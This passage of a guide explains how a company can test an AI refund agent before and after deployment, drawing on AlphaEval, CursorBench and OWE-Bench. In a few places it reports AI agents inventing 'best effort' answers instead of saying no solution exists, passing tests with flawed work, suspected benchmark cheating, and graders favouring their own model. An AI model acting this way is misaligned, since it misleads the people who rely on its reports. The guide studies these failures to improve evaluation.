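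The company should then run the agent alongside its normal process for a while, without acting on the results. After launch, staff should read a random sample of the rejected applications every week. If these reviews reveal the problem within 20 working days instead of 250, the expected number of wrongful rejections falls from 375 to 30, and the company may still be able to call those 30 people back.

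## Build a deployment-specific test and keep it valid

A local test of about 200 requests is worth its cost to the retailer only if it matches the shop and keeps matching it as the shop changes.

Few companies have such a test. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on people for evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Developers' biggest problem was reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time. The survey ended in November 2025, and teams may let newer agents work alone for longer.

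*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, nine inspected a small set of examples by hand, and only three had a structured test set with automatic grading. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had little confidence that a new model or prompt had improved their product. The companies all had ties to one startup accelerator, so they may not be typical, but a retailer that merely buys an agent is unlikely to be better prepared.

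### Start with real requests and the people who judge them

Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark, AlphaEval, by turning the work of seven companies into 94 tasks in four stages. First, they looked for partners with real professional work that an agent could attempt. Second, they met with each company at least weekly for about a month to learn what the work involved. One company said it needed to convert Word documents into JSON, a standard data format. Through the meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would have to identify a clinical trial's phase, extract the rules for that phase, match them to fields in a form and check the result against other constraints.

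Third, the researchers put each task into a standard package containing the request, the input files, the settings and a grading script. They kept requests as vague as the originals. Fourth, they tried agents on the tasks and revised the grading with each company, usually three or four times.

The retailer can follow the same stages on a smaller scale. It should draw its requests at random and store each one with the records as they stood when the request arrived, including the order's status and the refund policy at the time. If the test uses today's records, the order may already show the refund that the agent is supposed to issue. The retailer should also replace real names and card numbers with invented ones.

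The sample should include requests the agent ought to refuse. When AlphaEval's procurement tasks had contradictory requirements, most agents' responses offered an invented "best effort" solution instead of reporting that no solution existed. A refund agent with the same habit might pay customers who are owed nothing.

The people who will judge the agent's work should agree on the right outcome for each request before they see any agent's answer. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the benchmark's tests, so developers shouldn't write the standard alone. Past decisions are a useful starting point, but staff sometimes make mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that experts also leave out requirements they consider obvious. The retailer can uncover some of these by showing staff a few bad refund conversations and asking what is wrong with each.

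### What AlphaEval found

Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The scores varied widely by field:

| Field | Example task | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | Report on what happened to well-funded AI startups | 62.0 | 76.4 |
| Procurement | Find the cheapest set of circuit boards that meets the requirements | 61.7 | 88.1 |
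| Software engineering | Build a poetry app from a written specification | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Finance | Write a market report from a startup's business plan | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Healthcare | Calculate the dates of patients' visits in a clinical trial | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Human resources | Choose six of 24 applicants to interview | 30.0 | 38.9 |

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100 across the six fields. The same model averaged 61.85 in Cursor, 61.31 in GitHub Copilot and 53.45 in Codex. The gap between Claude Code and Codex was 24 points in finance but only four in procurement, where Cursor and GitHub Copilot both scored higher than either. A company buying an agent for procurement would therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

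Lu and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence of a large gap between research benchmarks and production. The scores alone don't prove this, because no human professionals attempted the same tasks and each field had its own scoring rules. Newer models would probably score higher, too.

The hiring result is easier to interpret because it can be compared with chance. The score measures how closely the agent's choices match the company's actual interview list. If that list also had six names, choosing six of the 24 applicants at random would score 25 on average. The agents' score of 30 is barely better than that, assuming the other hiring tasks were similar. Some of the company's choices may have been arbitrary, and no agent could reliably reproduce those.

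AlphaEval is close to a deployment-specific test for the seven companies, but for everyone else it is a generic benchmark with unusually realistic tasks. The retailer can borrow its method but would learn very little about refunds from its scores.

### Use safe copies of the tools

The retailer can reuse the copies of its tools from the harness comparison, replacing the benchmark's data with its own saved records. It should reset the copied database before each attempt and check the refund record afterwards instead of trusting a tool's success message.

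Before paying people to grade conversations, the retailer or its vendor should run ordinary software tests on the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agent systems. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines of code that depend on the model's output, with a range of 5% to 93% across systems. When the researchers planted artificial faults in that code, the developers' tests caught about a third. The researchers' test generator found 122 faults in the systems, 88 of them previously unknown.

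A refund harness might fail if the model leaves out the order number, writes the amount as "forty dollars" or calls the refund function twice at once. A developer can feed these outputs directly to the harness, without running the model. In full conversations, such outputs might be too rare for 200 attempts to reveal the failure.

### Check the grader and fix the passing mark

A program can check the amount, the card and the order status. A language model can judge whether the agent explained the refund clearly, and people can check a random sample of its verdicts.

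AlphaEval combined several kinds of check in each task. Two experts reviewed 1,000 of its language-model judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the stricter expert on 85.0% and with the more lenient one on 89.7%, while the experts agreed with each other on 84.7%. Agreement was good, but the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the highest-scoring model, and language models can favour their own work. Opus 4.6 also did best on procurement, which a program graded, so favouritism can't explain its whole lead. The retailer can reduce the risk of favouritism by using a grader from a different developer than the agent's.

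The retailer should also decide what counts as a pass before it runs any agent, because once it sees a result it may be tempted to decide that the result is good enough. Under the moderate check in the staffing example, each refund takes 2 + 8(1 − p) minutes of staff time, where p is the agent's success rate. The agent must therefore succeed at least half the time to save a quarter of the eight minutes that staff need without it. On 200 requests, the retailer might require 112 successes. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would pass only about 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% would pass about 89% of the time. An agent that sends any payment to the wrong card should fail, however many successes it has.

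The retailer should then run at least some of the requests several times. A single run can't show whether an agent that succeeds half the time overall always succeeds on the same half of the requests or has an even chance on every one. In the first case, the retailer may be able to send the difficult requests to staff. In the second, staff need to check everything.

Repeated runs also show how much a score varies by chance. Lu and colleagues ran their best combination three times and reported a 95% interval of ±1.83 points, but that figure is one standard deviation of the three results. The usual 95% interval for an average of three runs would be about ±4.5 points, so Claude Code's 2.6-point lead over Cursor could easily be noise.

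### Move from shadow use to full release

Even a good test on past requests leaves much unknown. The retailer can find out the rest gradually, giving the agent more freedom at each stage:

| Stage | What the agent does | What this stage can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One run on past requests | Works with copied tools | Whether it can meet the retailer's standard |
| Repeated runs | Attempts the same requests again | Whether it succeeds consistently |
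| Shadow use | Reads live requests and proposes actions, but changes nothing | Problems with current requests, live records and outages |
| Limited pilot | Serves a small share of customers, with low refund limits | How customers respond and how staff use its work |
| Monitored release | Handles all suitable requests | Rare failures, heavy demand and customers who learn to exploit it |

In shadow use, staff handle each request as usual without seeing the agent's proposal. The code prevents the agent from changing any record. If the agent's proposal differs from what staff did, a supervisor should judge both without knowing which is which, because the staff member may have been wrong.

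Shadow use works poorly for long conversations. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the staff member asked for the order number, the customer answers only the staff member, so nobody knows how the agent's conversation would have gone. A simulated customer could continue it, but with the limitations described earlier.

A pilot lets the retailer see how real customers respond. Manning's textbook chapter on evaluating AI models cites feedback loops and effects on user experience as reasons offline tests can't replace live ones. For example, a correct but curt refusal might make customers complain again, creating more work than the agent saves.

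If the retailer sends 5% of its 330 daily refunds to the agent, it will have about 230 cases after two weeks. It should assign customers at random, because staff might otherwise choose easy cases. It should also save each of the agent's proposals before anyone corrects it. Finally, it should compare how often the agent's customers complain again with how often customers served by staff alone do.

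A pilot of this size can easily miss rare failures, so the retailer should keep its limits on payments after the pilot and continue to review a random sample of refunds every week. It should also have staff continue to serve a small random share of customers without the agent. If complaints rise at Christmas in both groups, the cause is probably the season rather than the agent.

### How Cursor connects its test to real use

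Cursor, which sells a coding agent, says it builds its test, CursorBench, from its engineers' work. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave the agent. After some cleaning, the request becomes a task and the engineer's code becomes a reference solution. The grader is also an agent and can accept solutions that differ from the reference.

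The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, reports that the median CursorBench request has 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines. In the two versions of SWE-bench it uses for comparison, typical requests have 1,185 to 3,055 characters and typical solutions change 7 to 10 lines. In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent must find the cause, a bug in a build tool, using logs that also contain unrelated warnings. The agent runs with the same software that Cursor's customers use.

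Tracing requests from finished code can miss cases where the agent did so badly that the engineer gave up, because there may be no finished code to trace. If the retailer built its test only from completed refunds, it would likewise miss customers who abandoned the conversation. Cursor has since added tasks such as planning and understanding code, which don't have to end in a code change.

Cursor also tests changes on live users by giving them different versions of the harness, as Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after a fixed time. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. In one experiment, a more expensive model for summarising earlier work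 made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea.

These measures are imperfect, since developers can keep bad code or delete good code for reasons unrelated to its quality. But if a new version scores higher on CursorBench and users keep less of its code, Cursor has reason to investigate the test. The retailer could similarly track how many refunds staff or customers reopen within 30 days.

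### Can outsiders trust CursorBench?

Cursor claims that CursorBench agrees with its online measures better than public benchmarks do, and in March 2026 it published a chart to support this. Outsiders can't check the claim because the tasks and user data are private. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* gives approximate values read from the chart, but several differ from Cursor's published scores. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench results, but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard.

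Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells its own models alongside its rivals', and IDC (2026) reports that SpaceX now controls both Cursor and the Grok models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's model Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks but first on CursorBench when all models used their default settings. The test could be biased, or Composer could have a real advantage, because Cursor trained it to work with Cursor's own harness. A Cursor customer would benefit from such an advantage, but a company using another harness might not.

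Private tasks can also leak. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* claimed that using internal sessions completely avoided contamination of the training data. Later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the model's training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement.

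The current CursorBench leaderboard, version 4.1, is some evidence against crude favouritism. Grok 4.7, which Cursor helped train, ranks only 22nd of 53 entries, at 48.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4%. (Many models appear several times, with different amounts of reasoning.) CursorBench is probably a good tool for Cursor's own decisions, and outsiders can reasonably use it as one benchmark among several. But it isn't an independent test, and its scores may not predict how well models will do on an outsider's own code.

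### Why scores on known cases are too high

A local test with few cases gives noisy results, and they can also be too high if the retailer keeps adjusting the agent until it passes. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a prompt, all with a true success rate of 50%, and adopts the first to reach 112 successes out of 200. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

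*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had 4 to 18 hours to improve their work using visible cases. The benchmark then applied the same scoring rule to the visible cases and to hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where the two could be compared, scores averaged 18 points higher on the visible cases. Agents had expected a gap of only 5.5 points.

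The gap depended on how the hidden cases differed from the known ones. On the nine tasks where the researchers drew both sets the same way, it averaged 10.6 points. Drawing the cases alike doesn't guarantee a small gap, though. It was at most 3.1 points on five of those tasks, so the other four must have averaged about 20 or more. Where the hidden cases differed by design, the gap averaged 23.8 points, or 9.0 without two tasks that required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions. On those two, scores on the known cases were 67 to 70 points too high.

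Known cases were more useful for comparing solutions. The 14 models ranked in almost the same order on known and hidden cases (rank correlation 0.96), although Gemini 4 Argon would have risen from eighth to fifth on known cases alone. When Cole and colleagues picked the best of eight attempts by known score, they gained about half as much as they would have by using the hidden score. The retailer can therefore use known requests to choose between two prompts, but needs hidden ones to estimate how well the chosen prompt will do.

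Running more checks on the same cases didn't help. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour and told some of them to check every change against the known cases. Those agents were more likely to leave their work unchanged, but scored no better on hidden cases than agents given a neutral instruction.

These gaps may be larger or smaller for refunds, partly because Cole and colleagues selected tasks that leading models found difficult. The retailer can measure its own gap by keeping three sets of requests: one that developers may study, a hidden set from the same months, and a hidden set from a later month. If the agent succeeds on 72%, 61% and 52% of them, the 11-point drop between the first two sets suggests that developers tuned the agent to the requests they could study. The 9-point drop between the two hidden sets suggests that the requests changed. With 100 requests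 in each set, chance could explain either drop alone, but probably not the full 20 points.

Once developers have read the failures in a hidden set, it is no longer hidden. They can add it to the known requests and draw a new hidden set.

### Graders drift and requests go out of date

A score can also change because the grader has changed. The vendor may update the grading model, or staff may become stricter as they get used to better work. Several of AlphaEval's partner companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved.

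The retailer can keep about 50 conversations with agreed verdicts and regrade them whenever the grading model or its instructions change, to check whether the verdicts shift. If the retailer deliberately raises its standard, it should also regrade the old agent's saved conversations by the new standard. Otherwise a new agent might look worse only because it was graded more strictly.

Users' requests also change, sometimes because of the agent itself. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how developers increasingly asked agents to run long commands and analyse data, so Cursor changed the mix of tasks in its test, which it refreshes every two to three months. A retailer might do better to refresh its test when it adds a product line or changes courier than on a fixed schedule.

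Scores from different versions of a test aren't comparable. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, apparently on an earlier version. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% on version 4.1 at the same reasoning setting, most likely because the tasks became harder. When the retailer replaces its test requests, it should run the current agent on both the old and the new set to learn how much of any difference in scores comes from the test.

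Fable 5's score was so high that Cursor's team suspected cheating and read the model's records on the hardest tasks before accepting the result. The retailer should do the same after a sudden improvement.

### Changes that call for a new test

Some changes invalidate only part of the old evidence, so the retailer needn't repeat everything each time:

| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to run again |
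|---|---|---|
| Model | Any behaviour may change, including how the model uses tools | The hidden requests, the safety tests and a short period of shadow use |
| Prompt or stated limits | The agent may plan its work differently | The hidden requests |
| Tool or harness | The agent may misread new fields or errors | The software tests and all requests that use the tool |
| Refund policy | Some reference outcomes are now wrong | The affected requests, after staff correct the outcomes |
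| User group | New customers may ask for different things or write differently | A new sample from that group and a small pilot |

A new model often needs changes to the harness too. Heule and Katz explain that OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to edit files in different formats, and that a model makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor adjusts the harness for each new model, runs offline tests and has staff use it before release. It also runs every updated version of its own models through its tests, including CursorBench. That cycle, from collecting user data to release, takes about five hours.

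A small change in wording can change an agent's score. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. If the retailer tells its agent to finish within a minute, its test should include that instruction.

A vendor may also change the model without telling its customers. The retailer should ask for a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and run a small automatic test every day. Suppose the test uses 30 requests, each of which the current agent gets right 98% of the time. Four or more failures would occur by chance on only about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year, so that result would be a good reason to investigate. The test should include a few requests that the agent must refuse, because a new model might handle ordinary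 returns just as well while approving more refunds for customers who aren't entitled to them.
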